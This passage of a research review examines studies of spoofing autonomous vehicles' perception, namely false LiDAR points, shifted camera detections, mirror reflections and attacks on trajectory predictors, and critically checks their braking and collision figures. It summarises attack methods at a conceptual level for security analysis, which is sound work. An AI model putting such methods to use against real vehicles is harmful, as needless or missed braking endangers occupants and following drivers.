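The camera images could also have revealed that the track was false. Accelerating at 7.3 metres per second squared for two seconds, the false car would have come from 35 metres away to about 20. A real car doing this would look 1.7 times as wide by the end, whereas a stationary car would stay the same width. A series of images therefore shows whether the distance is shrinking, even if the distance can't be determined from a single image. The tracker in the experiment followed only the centres of the 3D boxes, so it didn't compare widths.

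No planner was run on this track. Hallyburton and colleagues say that the predicted collision can trigger dangerous and unnecessary avoidance manoeuvres, but they inferred this from the prediction and did not observe a manoeuvre. They also do not give the automated vehicle's speed. If it was still stopped at the junction with the other cars, emergency braking would have had no effect, and the false track could at most have kept it from setting off. Unnecessary braking would be dangerous only if the vehicle were moving, and more so if another vehicle were following closely. The same researchers did get Baidu's Apollo to brake for a false object, but in a different scene and using a simulator.

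The experiment also covers only one chosen scene and one detector, so it does not show how often such a track would form across many junctions.

### A real car that appears to speed away

In their second tracking experiment, Hallyburton and colleagues produced the opposite error. An automated vehicle follows a real car on a highway at the same speed, for example 25 metres per second (90 km/h), and adaptive cruise control keeps the gap. The tracker has followed the car for some time and has a precise estimate of its position and speed. Over five readings, or one second, the researchers gradually moved the car's detected position further away. The track then showed the car accelerating away instead of matching the automated vehicle's speed.

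The gate is narrow for such a well-established track, but the gradual shift passed it, as the slow drift did in the previous section. However, the filter's certainty about the car fell during the second. Such a drop is unusual for a car in plain view directly ahead, so software could treat it as a warning.

The researchers expect the cruise control to speed up and bring the vehicle dangerously close to the car ahead. Again, they ran no planner or controller, and the danger depends on how long the error lasts. At 25 metres per second, a two-second gap is 50 metres. If the car ahead holds its speed, the vehicle needs ten seconds to close that gap when accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, and about seven seconds at 2. One second of false acceleration at the lower rate shortens the gap by half a metre and leaves the vehicle 1 metre per second too fast. A crash would require the false readings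 to continue for much longer, or the tracker to fail to pick up the real car again afterwards.

Unlike the intersection case, the highway case requires no implausible motion. Cars often pull ahead on highways, so an acceleration limit would have to be very tight to rule out this motion.

### Shifting existing tracks in camera images

Before these experiments, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020) had applied the idea of misleading the tracker through its own error correction to camera images in *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough*. At the time, most researchers judged an attack by whether it fooled the detector. Jia, Lu and colleagues pointed out that a tracker corrects most such errors. In a common configuration for video at 30 frames a second, the tracker creates a track only after six frames with a detection and deletes it only after 60 frames without one. To make a car disappear by suppressing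 its detections, an attacker would have to succeed in 60 frames in a row, which none of the known attacks could do.

Jia and colleagues instead shifted the detected box of a car slightly to one side. The tracker matched the shifted box to the existing track and estimated that the car was moving sideways. Once the interference stopped, the detector again located the car correctly, but by then the track had moved too far away for the tracker to match the two. The old track continued without a car, and the real car had no track until the tracker had received enough detections to create a new one.

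The researchers drew 100 clips at random from the Berkeley Deep Drive dataset and picked 20 of them by hand. In ten, they tried to move a parked car's track into the road, which could make the automated vehicle brake unnecessarily. In the other ten, they tried to move the track of a car ahead out of the vehicle's path. On average, altering two to three frames was enough. With three altered frames, the success rate was close to 100%, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only suppressed detections. The tracks of parked cars were easier to shift than those of moving cars.

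Success here means that the tracker could no longer match the real car to any existing track. This measure doesn't include time-to-impact or the vehicle's response, and all the changes were digital. It also doesn't reflect how much the consequences depend on the tracker's settings. If the tracker deletes the false track after 60 frames, the track can survive for two seconds, long enough for a planner to brake hard. The researchers also tested deletion after five frames, and noted that real systems tend to use smaller values than recommended. Altering two to three frames was again enough on average, but the false track would be gone after 0.17 seconds.

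The method was designed for trackers that match boxes by how much they overlap, the most common kind at the time. *F&F Attack* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) later observed that attacks on this matching step may need a separate design for each model.

### Misleading a learned predictor

When the prediction module is a neural network, small changes in a track's history can have large effects on the predicted path. Most studies measure the effect with two numbers. If pₖ is the predicted position at step k, sₖ the true one and n the number of steps, the average displacement error is

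(1/n)·Σ|pₖ − sₖ|

and the final displacement error is |pₙ − sₙ|, the distance at the last step.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested three predictors on 100 scenes from each of the three datasets above. They altered one car's recent path by up to a metre, keeping its speed and acceleration within the normal range for that dataset. The average error rose by 167% and the final error by 150%. In 62% of cases the prediction was off by more than 1.85 metres, half the width of a lane. On Apolloscape, shifts of no more than 0.2 metres raised the average error by 86%. The calculations in the previous section also assumed sensor noise of 0.2 metres, although random noise would rarely fall in the most harmful pattern.

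When the researchers attacked a single prediction on Apolloscape, 54% of the deviations exceeded half a lane. This fell to 22% when they tried to mislead every prediction over three seconds. Giving one of the predictors a map reduced its average error by 31% under attack and by 22% without an attack.

In these experiments, the attacker is supposed to drive a real car along the altered path, so the track is correct and only the prediction is wrong. In one example, a car travelling beside the automated vehicle wobbled slightly, and the predictor forecast a lane change. The researchers calculated from Apollo's planning rules that the automated vehicle would brake at 12 metres per second squared. Few cars can brake that hard even on a dry road, so the figure is best read as a demand for full braking.

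A larger prediction error isn't necessarily more dangerous. If the software predicts that a parked car will reverse away, the error may be large, but the planner doesn't need to react. In tests of two predictors on nuScenes, an attack by Cao, Xiao and colleagues raised the usual error measures by more than 50%, but measures weighted by relevance to planning by only 37%. According to *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024), which covers 17 papers, most research still relies on the average and final errors, which don't measure how an attack affects the vehicle.

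*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) included the planner in its experiments. The researchers took 100 nuScenes scenes in which the recording vehicle approaches a parked car, and simulated small objects near the parked car that disturbed its detected box. The tracker gave the parked car a false motion, and the predictor extended it into the road. The predicted path crossed the recording vehicle's planned path in up to 63% of cases. With a predictor that the attack had not been designed for, the maximum was 31%.

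The planner then produced new paths for 400 combinations of scene and speed, and Lou and colleagues classed more than half of them as hazardous. They counted a path as a "sudden brake" if it fell more than 2 metres behind the original one. Over a three-second plan, a steady deceleration of 0.44 metres per second squared is enough to do this, and most passengers would not notice it. Some of these paths may have contained hard braking, but the count doesn't separate them from paths with mild braking.

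*Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the method so that the disturbance lasts over several readings. The researchers selected 50 nuScenes scenes by hand and used three measures. The trajectory distance is the average distance between the parked car's predicted path and the vehicle's original plan. The planning-response error is the average distance between the vehicle's plans with and without the attack. No vehicle crashed, and the collision rate is the share of scenes in which the outlines of the two cars are predicted to overlap at any of six future steps if the vehicle keeps to its original plan.

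| Method | Collision rate, predictor known to the attacker | Collision rate, other predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 27% | 14% |
| Lou and colleagues' method | 42% | 28% |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 64% | 26% |

The new method's advantage disappears with the other predictor, where the two methods' rates, 26% and 28%, differ by one scene out of 50. Changing one setting of the search also moved the 64% rate to between 44% and 68%, with no clear trend. Across four consecutive predictions, however, the new method's average collision rate was 53%, compared with 26% for the older method, and a conflict that persists gives the planner more reason to act.

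The planner's typical response in this test looks more like ordinary braking than an emergency stop. The average planning-response error was 2.4 metres. This corresponds to a deceleration of 1.3 metres per second squared if the six steps are half a second apart, as is usual with this dataset, and the whole difference came from steady braking. If the planner reacted only in the 64% of scenes with a predicted conflict, the figure would be 2.0, which is still below Autoware's default of 2.5 for an emergency stop. However, the average could include a few very hard stops.

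All the rates above apply to scenes that the researchers chose because they suited the attack, and the highest rates assume an attacker who knows the vehicle's software in detail. These rates are very weak evidence of how often a vehicle would meet such a situation in traffic.

### The recording does not brake

When software running on a recording decides to brake, the recorded vehicle keeps going. If the vehicle was travelling at 10 metres per second and the software calls for a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the braking vehicle would be only 0.1 metres behind its recorded position after 0.2 seconds, and the next scan is still a good approximation of what its sensors would detect. After one second the difference is 2.5 metres. After two seconds the vehicle would have stopped, 10 metres behind its recorded position, but the sensor data still show the road from a car moving at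 10 metres per second.

The error can go in either direction. Once the vehicle slows, false detections may no longer line up with the real car, so the track may break up and the vehicle may release the brakes after a moment. The predicted conflict may instead persist and bring the vehicle to a full stop. A recording can't show which would happen. It also can't show whether a driver behind would react too late, because the recorded traffic was responding to a vehicle that never braked.

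Lou and colleagues partly addressed this problem by choosing frames that imitate a vehicle travelling at 0.5 to 1.5 times its recorded speed. This tests whether the attack depends on a particular speed, but the planner still can't change the speed. Hallyburton and colleagues ran into the same limit in their Apollo test. They altered recorded data from a simulator, let Apollo compute its commands and then replayed those commands. The two runs matched until the vehicle began emergency braking. After that, Apollo's commands were based on sensor data from a drive in which the vehicle had not braked.

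## Experiments in driving simulators

A simulated vehicle slows down when its software brakes, which a vehicle in recorded data cannot do. Simulated traffic can also respond, so researchers can observe whether an unnecessary stop leads to a rear-end collision. However, the tyres, the sensors and the other drivers are all modelled, and inaccuracies in any of these models can make a stop look more or less dangerous than it would be on a road.

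### From 43 km/h to a standstill in a second

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment in which Baidu's Apollo received LiDAR data with a cluster of false points close in front of the car. Apollo detected an obstacle and braked from 43 km/h to a stop in about one second.

43 km/h is 11.9 metres per second, so the deceleration was about 12 metres per second squared, or 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity. Ordinary tyres on dry asphalt allow roughly 8 to 10. The simulated car could exceed that limit because the test ran in Sim-control, a tool built into Apollo that has no physics engine and moves the car exactly as the planner specifies. A later calculation by Zhang, Hu and colleagues from Apollo's planning rules also gave 12, again without accounting for tyre grip.

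At 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 43 km/h needs 1.5 seconds and 8.9 metres to stop, instead of 1 second and 6 metres. That is still a violent stop, but it gives the driver behind another half second and 3 metres. The 2019 test is good evidence that Apollo would have commanded a full stop for a false object, but it can't show how quickly a real car would have braked in response.

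For the Apollo test mentioned earlier, Hallyburton and colleagues used LGSVL, a simulator with a physics engine. It simulated a camera and a 32-beam LiDAR. The automated vehicle was behind another car, which Apollo detected correctly. Partway through the drive, false points appeared between the two. Apollo detected them as a new object close ahead and began emergency braking, and the vehicle stopped in the middle of the lane.

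The researchers replayed Apollo's commands because they saw no clear way to change LGSVL's sensor data during a drive. The replay matched the original drive only until the braking began, so it is sound evidence that the car would start braking but weaker evidence that it would stop completely. The published account covers one scene and does not give the speed or the number of repetitions.

They had also planned to place the false object behind the car ahead, where detectors had proved more vulnerable in their recorded data, but gave this up because Apollo could barely evade even a real oncoming car. They therefore never used the simulator to test their false track at the intersection, which approached the vehicle head-on. This version of Apollo might have done little in response, but that would not make the vehicle safe, because it would also do little about a real oncoming car.

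### False data during the drive

In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran Apollo 7.0 in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, instead of replaying data, so Apollo's braking changed what the sensors recorded next. They altered the LiDAR data on its way from the simulated sensor to the driving software. They assume an attacker who has compromised the LiDAR and knows its data format and technical specifications, but not where the other cars are.

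In one test, Apollo was planning a straight path along a clear lane when a false object appeared. Apollo braked hard to avoid it. In another, the software received earlier LiDAR scans in reverse order, and the vehicle crashed into a stopped car. In the undisturbed run, it had stopped behind that car. The researchers report no speeds, decelerations or numbers of runs, so the tests show that such outcomes are possible, but not how often they occur.

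Apollo braked although the camera should have shown an empty lane. The researchers suggest that Apollo relies mainly on LiDAR for the positions of objects, and their tests of a separate tracker on recorded data are consistent with this. Random errors with a standard deviation of 100 pixels in the camera's bounding boxes hardly affected this tracker, while errors of half a metre in the LiDAR positions made it much worse. A second sensor does little to rule out a false object if the software gives its data so little weight.

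The researchers conclude that attacks on the camera alone have minimal effect on safety when a vehicle also has LiDAR. A study three years earlier found the opposite.

### Timing, target and scene

In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) made Apollo brake by altering only camera images. They ran Apollo 5.0 in LGSVL with two cameras and a LiDAR, on a virtual street where the vehicle normally cruised at 45 km/h. Their malware shifted the detected box around one car or pedestrian sideways, so the tracker reported false motion. A parked car might appear to pull out, or a car ahead might appear to leave the lane. The attacker needs access to the camera feed inside the vehicle and detailed knowledge of the vehicle's software.

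The malware acts only when it predicts a large loss of safety margin. Jha and colleagues define this margin as the distance the vehicle can travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs to stop comfortably. They report that the malware forced emergency braking in 75.2% of runs, compared with 2.3% for random interference.

| Real situation | False perception | Runs | Runs with emergency braking |
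|---|---|---|---|
| Car parked beside the lane | Car moves into the lane | 148 | 140 (95%) |
| Pedestrian standing beside the lane | Pedestrian moves into the lane | 135 | 106 (79%) |
| Slower car ahead | Car has vanished or is leaving the lane | 286 | 123 (43%) |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | Pedestrian has vanished or is leaving the lane | 282 | 271 (96%) |
| Following a car in mixed traffic | Random target, motion, moment and duration | 131 | 3 (2%) |

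Braking was needless only in the scenarios with the parked car and the standing pedestrian, which produced 246 emergency stops in 283 runs. That rate, 87%, is about 38 times the rate under random attacks. In the other 568 runs, the malware hid or displaced a real hazard. Braking was the right response there, but it often came too late, and 299 of the runs ended in a crash. The headline figure of 640 emergency stops in 851 runs combines both groups.

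Neither ratio isolates the effect of timing, because the random runs used a different scene and many of them must have involved a target or a false motion that gave Apollo no reason to brake. For example, if a car ahead seems to leave the lane, the vehicle can speed up. The random rate is also based on only three events. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 6.5%, so the 33-fold ratio could be anywhere between about 12 and 150.

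The needless stops occurred even though the LiDAR data still placed the parked car beside the lane, which suggests that LiDAR doesn't make the camera irrelevant. The type of error may explain the difference from the 2023 study. That study added random noise to the camera boxes, which a Kalman filter largely averages out, whereas the malware shifted them consistently in one direction, which a filter treats as motion. The two studies also used different tracking software, so they don't settle how well LiDAR protects a vehicle against false camera data.

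Jha and colleagues recorded no crashes in the two scenes where the vehicle braked needlessly, and they do not describe a car following it in either. They mention possible injuries to passengers but did not simulate any.

### The car behind

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) added a following car in *Seeing is Deceiving*. A mirror beside the road can deflect a laser pulse onto another surface and return the reflection to the LiDAR along the same path. The LiDAR calculates the surface's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it reports a surface behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. The researchers fitted formulas for these false points to scans they had recorded outdoors at low speed, then used them to add false points to simulated LiDAR data in CARLA.

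Two cars approach a T-junction. BehaviorAgent, a driving program supplied with CARLA, controls the first, and a basic car-following rule controls the second. When the false points appear, the first car brakes from just over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second. This deceleration of about 7 metres per second squared is hard braking, but possible on a dry road. The second car keeps its speed, brakes late and hits the first.

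According to Yahia and colleagues, this sequence "consistently results in a high-speed rear-end collision". "High-speed" is an exaggeration, since the initial speed was about 25 km/h. Their evidence for "consistently" comes from three mirror arrangements, which produced about 200, 55 and 25 false points. All three led to an emergency stop and a collision, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

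Whether the cars collide depends on the follower at least as much as on the false object. Suppose both cars travel at speed v and the front car brakes with deceleration a. The follower starts braking t seconds later, with a deceleration b no greater than a. It travels v·t + v²/(2b) before it stops, while the front car travels v²/(2a). Dividing the difference by v gives the time gap that the follower needs to avoid a collision:

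h = t + (v/2)·(1/b − 1/a)

At 25 km/h, with the front car braking at 7 m/s² and the follower at 5 m/s², the second term is 0.2 seconds. A follower with a reaction time of 1.2 seconds, the allowance in Ma and colleagues' warning system, needs a gap of 1.4 seconds, or just under 10 metres. With a two-second gap, the follower could take 1.8 seconds to react and still stop in time. The simulated follower must have been closer than that, reacted more slowly or braked less hard. The researchers describe it as keeping a safe distance but don't state its response time or braking limit.

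Higher speeds leave the driver behind much less time to react. At 100 km/h with the same decelerations, the second term grows to 0.8 seconds, so a driver two seconds behind has to react within 1.2 seconds. A needless stop on a motorway could therefore cause a collision even if the driver behind is reasonably attentive. The CARLA scenario doesn't test this case.

How the false points led to braking is also unclear. The standard BehaviorAgent gets the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator, not from LiDAR data, so the researchers must have added some link between the LiDAR data and the agent. They refer to a "perception stack" that identified the cluster as a hazard, but they don't name a detector or tracker for the simulation or mention a camera that might have contradicted the LiDAR.

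This gap is most serious for the cluster of 25 points. The real car in Hallyburton and colleagues' recorded scene returned 238 points from 25 metres away, and a nearer car would normally return more. A detector trained on real cars might well ignore 25 points at close range. With the fitted values in the paper's appendix, the published formula gives about 140, 85 and 3 points instead of the listed 200, 55 and 25. The fit may vary with the mirror's angle, which a single set of values would not capture, but three points would be a very weak basis for an emergency stop.

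### Emergency braking on a fixed rule

A false object can trigger emergency braking even if it disappears almost immediately. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl simulated a car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking (AEB) in six kinds of traffic, including highway following, stop-and-go traffic and sudden cut-ins. They don't name the simulator. The car detected objects with LiDAR and followed them with a simple tracker. The AEB braked when the time-to-impact with the nearest obstacle ahead fell below 1.2 seconds, and the cruise control kept a minimum time gap of 1.8 seconds.

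Ganiuly and colleagues inserted errors directly into the detector's output rather than trying to deceive the detector. Their experiment therefore examines how a controller responds once a false object has passed detection, separately from whether an attacker could create that object.

On the highway, a false obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs. In nearly three quarters of these cases, the obstacle existed for less than 0.3 seconds, so a LiDAR scanning ten times a second would detect it two or three times at most. A tracker that publishes only tracks with at least three measurements, as Autoware's does by default, would have kept many of these obstacles from reaching the braking function. The result is therefore strong evidence about a simple braking rule that accepts new objects immediately, but much weaker evidence about a full driving system.

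Very brief braking would also do little harm. At 6.5 metres per second squared, braking for 0.3 seconds reduces the speed by about 2 metres per second, or 7 km/h. The danger is greater if the brakes stay on after the obstacle has gone. The researchers describe the AEB's decision as irreversible, which suggests that the brakes did stay on, but they don't report how long the braking lasted or how often the car stopped completely.

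Peak deceleration exceeded 6.5 metres per second squared in 29.4% of the false braking events. In 38.7% of affected runs, a time gap fell below 1.2 seconds immediately afterwards. This is presumably the gap to a car behind, since braking normally widens the gap ahead. The researchers infer a risk of rear-end collisions from the short time gaps but report no such collisions.

Errors in locating real objects also caused problems. When the software underestimated distances in stop-and-go traffic, emergency braking became 46.2% more frequent and the average speed fell by 8.1%. Detections that came and went between scans made the car alternate between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs, so an unstable track can make the ride jerky without causing a full stop. Missed detections were more dangerous. When the software failed to detect the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of highway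 runs ended in a collision.

The percentages are hard to trust because the figures for undisturbed driving contradict each other. In 720 undisturbed runs, the lowest time-to-impact was reportedly 1.6 seconds, yet the AEB, set to activate at 1.2 seconds, activated in 6.1% of them. Peak deceleration reportedly never exceeded 6.0 metres per second squared, yet it exceeded 6.5 in 4.8% of events. The paper also doesn't state how many runs contained a false obstacle. The undisturbed tests used 120 runs for each kind of traffic, but no whole number of runs out of 120 gives 41.8%.

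### Comparing the simulations

The studies differ most in what had to happen between the false reading and the brakes, and in whether anyone was driving behind.

| Study | What decided to brake | Sensor that could contradict the false data | Following car | Runs with needless braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2019 | Apollo | None | None | One case |
| Jha and colleagues, 2020 | Apollo 5.0 | LiDAR | None described | 246 of 283 |
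| Hallyburton and colleagues, 2021 | Apollo | Camera, but a real car was in the same direction | None described | One scene |
| Hallyburton and colleagues, 2023 | Apollo 7.0 | Camera | None described | Number not given |
| Yahia and colleagues, 2025 | CARLA's BehaviorAgent | None described | Basic car-following rule | Three arrangements, number not given |
| Ganiuly and colleagues, 2025 | Fixed limit on time-to-impact | None | Not described | 41.8% on the highway |

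The two 2025 experiments have the weakest link between a false object and the decision to brake. A stricter tracker would probably reduce the effect that Ganiuly and colleagues found. A realistic detector or a camera check might have prevented the emergency stop in Yahia and colleagues' simulation, and a more alert follower might have avoided the collision. Their simulation is useful mainly for showing how a needless stop can injure people even if the stopping car's brakes and tyres work perfectly.

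The Apollo studies are more convincing on braking because a complete driving system made the decision and, in two of them, another sensor had contradictory data. Jha and colleagues provide the only large count, but their attacker had exceptional access and the scenes were chosen to suit the attack. None of these studies measured what happened to a following car. The evidence for needless braking and for its consequences therefore comes from different simulations, so multiplying their rates would not give a meaningful risk.

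All the Apollo results are also several years old. The newest version tested, 7.0, came out at the end of 2021. Later software may weight sensor data differently, and a learned planner may respond differently to the same false object.

The lack of cross-checks extends well beyond these six studies. Zhang and colleagues found in their survey that only four of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested against software that combines several sensors. They also warn that a detector, a tracker and a predictor connected in sequence are not equivalent to a real driving system, which may switch between algorithms or filter out small errors. Both 2025 simulations are open to this criticism.

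Most of the simulated false objects were also close to the vehicle, which is the harder case for an attacker using lasers. The simulations provide little evidence on false objects at medium range that appear dangerous only because of their predicted path, like the false track at the intersection. Jha and colleagues tested the most similar case, in which a real parked car falsely appeared to move sideways, causing Apollo to predict a conflict.

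An error in the vehicle's estimate of its own position can also make it misjudge how other cars are moving. Zhang and colleagues shifted that estimate by less than a metre in recorded nuScenes data, and the predictor then forecast that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle. They showed one example and did not include a planner that could react to the forecast. A simulator could test whether the vehicle would brake, and whether the false motion would persist after the vehicle slowed down.

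False messages from other vehicles raise a different problem. Shared perception is most useful for cars hidden behind a building or a lorry, where the receiving vehicle's camera and LiDAR can neither confirm nor refute a report. None of the six simulations includes such messages. Ganiuly and colleagues' method of inserting finished objects after the detector comes nearest. A fuller test would have to add the sender's identity, transmission delays and reports from other vehicles that can see the same place.

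## Experiments with real sensors and vehicles

In the simulations, researchers inserted false points into the LiDAR data. On a real road, a roadside laser has to hit a small sensor on a moving car, and its pulses have to arrive at the right instant. Hardware experiments test whether this is possible. Some examine only the raw points, while others follow the effects as far as a detection, a planned path or a vehicle actually stopping.

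### A stationary sensor and a parked car

To support their work on recorded data, Hallyburton and colleagues ran two tests with a real LiDAR. In the first, the sensor, a car and a laser transmitter behind the car stood still in a line. The researchers produced a cluster of false points behind the car and moved the cluster step by step, further away and then back. In the second, the car drove while the sensor and transmitter stayed in place. Both tests stopped at the raw point cloud, but according to the researchers, a detector would have placed the car where the false points were.

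The test shows that false points can move smoothly from scan to scan, as a false track requires, but not that this works on a moving vehicle. Hallyburton and colleagues argue that a stationary line also represents cars travelling together, because the distances between them stay the same. They acknowledge that nobody had fully demonstrated the method with the transmitter and the target car moving. On a real road, bumps, bends and small changes of speed would keep disturbing the alignment.

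The later *PLA-LiDAR* experiment shows how misleading the word "moving" can be. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, describes it as a test under dynamic conditions, with the attacker and the victim driving at similar speeds. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, lists its speed as zero because two cars driving side by side hardly move relative to each other. In the fastest earlier test on that list, the target moved at 5 km/h, and the aim was to hide objects rather than add them.

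### Older and newer LiDARs

Until 2023, researchers tested almost all of these attacks on a single sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) tested nine LiDARs, three older-generation and six newer. The sensors and the transmitter stood still, at most 10 metres apart.

The researchers could add more than 6,000 false points to the VLP-16's data in a shape of their choice, including a car. Earlier experiments had added about 200. A real car close ahead returns roughly 2,000 points, so on this sensor an attacker now has enough points to imitate a nearby car and no longer has to rely on a detector mistaking a sparse cluster for one.

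The false points were off by about 10 centimetres within a scan and about 35 centimetres from one scan to the next. The scan-to-scan error matters for tracking, but it is well within the 2.6 metres that the gate in the earlier example accepts. If this error is treated as random noise, five readings at five a second give an acceleration error of 4.7 metres per second squared, compared with 2.7 for a real car with 0.2 metres of noise. A false car would therefore seem to speed up and brake somewhat more erratically than a real one, but a few readings are not enough to tell them apart.

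In the tests of false objects, the researchers could not place a chosen shape in the data from any of the other six models. One of them, an older Velodyne, fires two lasers at once. A false pulse reaches both receivers, so false points always come in pairs at the same distance.

Many newer LiDARs vary the moment at which they fire. A LiDAR calculates distance as

d = c·t/2

where c is the speed of light and t the time between sending a pulse and receiving it. An error of 10 nanoseconds in t moves a point by 1.5 metres. If an attacker cannot predict when the sensor will fire, each false point ends up at a random distance and the shape falls apart. Other models use pulse fingerprinting, which means that they send pulses in a varying pattern and accept only echoes that match it. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other, and the protection against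 attackers is a side effect.

The newer sensors still accepted some false points, from 28 on one model to more than 19,000 on another. But random points don't form a car, and a tracker needs an object that reappears roughly where expected in the next scan. This is the most reassuring hardware result so far on false tracks, though it is less reassuring for operators of older sensors. Sato and colleagues do not estimate how many vehicles still use those sensors.

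Newer sensors remain vulnerable to jamming attacks, which hide real objects behind noise. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that existing countermeasures are not enough to prevent serious failures, such as missing a pedestrian. Jamming can also cause unnecessary braking without any false track. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues sensibly suggest that a vehicle should slow down when its LiDAR data become unreliable, but this would let an attacker who can only produce noise slow the vehicle.

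### A false wall at 60 km/h

In a study presented in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues moved the tests from the laboratory to a private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof at up to 60 km/h towards a roadside transmitter, which tracked the sensor from as far as 110 metres away. They used an older LiDAR, the same Velodyne model that produces false points in pairs, and created a false wall at a fixed place ahead of the car. A wall is probably possible on this sensor because neighbouring points on a flat surface are at nearly the same distance, but a car shape would be harder to create.

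The test covered only the raw points. The researchers write that "hard braking is inevitable" with more than 1,000 false points at around 20 metres, the braking distance they assume for 60 km/h. That doesn't follow, because the false points had already appeared much further away. The table lists the researchers' average point counts alongside the deceleration needed to stop before the wall, calculated from the middle of each distance range.

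| Distance to the wall | False points | Time-to-impact | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 248 | 3.3 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40–50 m | 623 | 2.7 s | 3.1 m/s² |
| 30–40 m | 897 | 2.1 s | 4.0 m/s² |
| 20–30 m | 1,016 | 1.5 s | 5.6 m/s² |
| 10–20 m | 676 | 0.9 s | 9.3 m/s² |

If the software treated the wall as an obstacle from 55 metres away, the vehicle could stop by braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, Autoware's default for an emergency stop. It would have to brake hard only if the software did so much later. The outcome depends on the detector, the tracker and the planner, and this test included none of them.

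In the same study, attacks hid a pedestrian from two newer LiDARs at speeds of up to 60 km/h. On one of them, the attack made the detector miss the pedestrian in at least 96% of readings until the car was 20 metres away. The result for the other, which uses pulse fingerprinting, is less clear. At 20 to 30 metres and 60 km/h, the reported success rate was 50%, but the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time even without an attack, so the attack may have had no effect at that distance. Between 50 and 60 metres, however, the attack reduced the detection rate from 100% to zero.

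### A vehicle that stopped for the wall

Sato and colleagues also tested LiDAR spoofing on a small vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an older version of Autoware. They describe this as the first such attack on a vehicle controlled by driving software. The vehicle drove at up to 15 km/h on a private road at night. When the false wall appeared, the vehicle stopped in front of it and stayed there while the attack continued.

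Here the false points did lead to braking, but the conditions made this easier. The detector grouped nearby points into objects, so the false points did not have to resemble any particular object. The vehicle was also travelling at only 15 km/h. At that speed, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared stops it in 3.5 metres, which most passengers would find firm but not violent.

The researchers consider it very likely that the same consequences would occur at high speed, but their site was too small to test this. They produced false points at 60 km/h without running driving software, and showed the software braking at 15 km/h. Combining these results is reasonable for this older LiDAR and a permissive detector, but much less convincing for a newer sensor or a vehicle that checks LiDAR detections against a camera. The researchers expect fusion with other types of sensor to help, but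 consider it far from sufficient. A journal article by the same group, Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *From Lab to Road*, extends the work to detecting such attacks.

### False objects from mirrors

A mirror reflects the LiDAR's own pulse, so the false echo has the correct pulse fingerprint and arrives at the expected time. In the 2023 tests, a laser produced only 28 false points on a 32-beam Ouster OS1. Yahia and colleagues used mirrors with a 128-beam sensor from the same family and produced a cluster that resembled a vehicle.

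The researchers first drove the test car by hand at 8 km/h past fixed mirrors in a closed car park and on an adjacent campus road. False points appeared in all of these trials. Autoware's neural-network detector labelled some clusters of these points as unknown objects and others as cars, with a confidence of up to 74%.

The researchers then let Autoware drive the car at the same speed, with a safety driver on board, and the car stopped for the false object. In one setup, the object appeared only a few metres ahead when the car was well into a turn, and the car stopped abruptly. In another, the object appeared before the turn, and the car stopped early. The planner treated the object as an obstacle even when the detector could not identify it. Yahia and colleagues write that the planner stopped the car "in every successful attack", but we can't tell from this how many attacks failed.

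The low speed limits what the test can show about injuries. Suppose the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and a driver behind reacts after 1.2 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Under the following-distance formula used earlier, the driver behind needs a gap of less than 3 metres at 8 km/h, but about 28 metres at 60 km/h. The road test included no following car, so it could not reproduce the rear-end collision in the researchers' simulation.

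Windows, wet roads and glossy car bodies also reflect laser pulses like mirrors, so a car can stop for a reflection without being under attack.

### A parked car that seems to pull out

Lou and colleagues made a real, parked car appear to move, which is closer to the false tracks in the earlier sections than the stationary wall and mirror image were. They put two A3-sized pieces of cardboard near a parked Tesla and drove past in a test car with a LiDAR at 5 or 10 km/h. Afterwards, they ran the recorded data through a detector, a tracker, a predictor and a planner. The software predicted that the Tesla would move into the test car's path, and in the published examples it planned a sudden stop, but the test car itself did not brake.

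The planned path changed by more than 1 metre, the researchers' threshold for success, in 18 of 20 runs. None of the ten runs with randomly placed cardboard succeeded. The difference is clear even with so few runs, and it suggests that stray objects beside a parked car would rarely have this effect.

The success rate fell when conditions changed slightly:

| Change | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Cardboard 0.1 m from the intended position | 3 of 5 |
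| Cardboard 0.3 m from the intended position | 1 of 5 |
| Test car 1 m further left | 2 of 5 |
| Test car 1 m further right | 3 of 5 |

The threshold is low, as in the researchers' tests on recorded data. If the 1-metre change is an average over a three-second plan with half-second steps, a steady deceleration of about 0.5 metres per second squared is enough to reach it. The false prediction is also brief. Lou and colleagues note that a vehicle that brakes suddenly may return to normal driving in the following readings, because the effect weakens once the vehicle has passed a particular point. For a vehicle at 10 km/h, this would probably mean a short jolt.

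The attacker in this test must also know the vehicle's detector, tracker and predictor. Commercial robotaxi operators do not publish these, but the researchers suggest that an attacker could obtain them by analysing an identical vehicle.

### How far the false readings got

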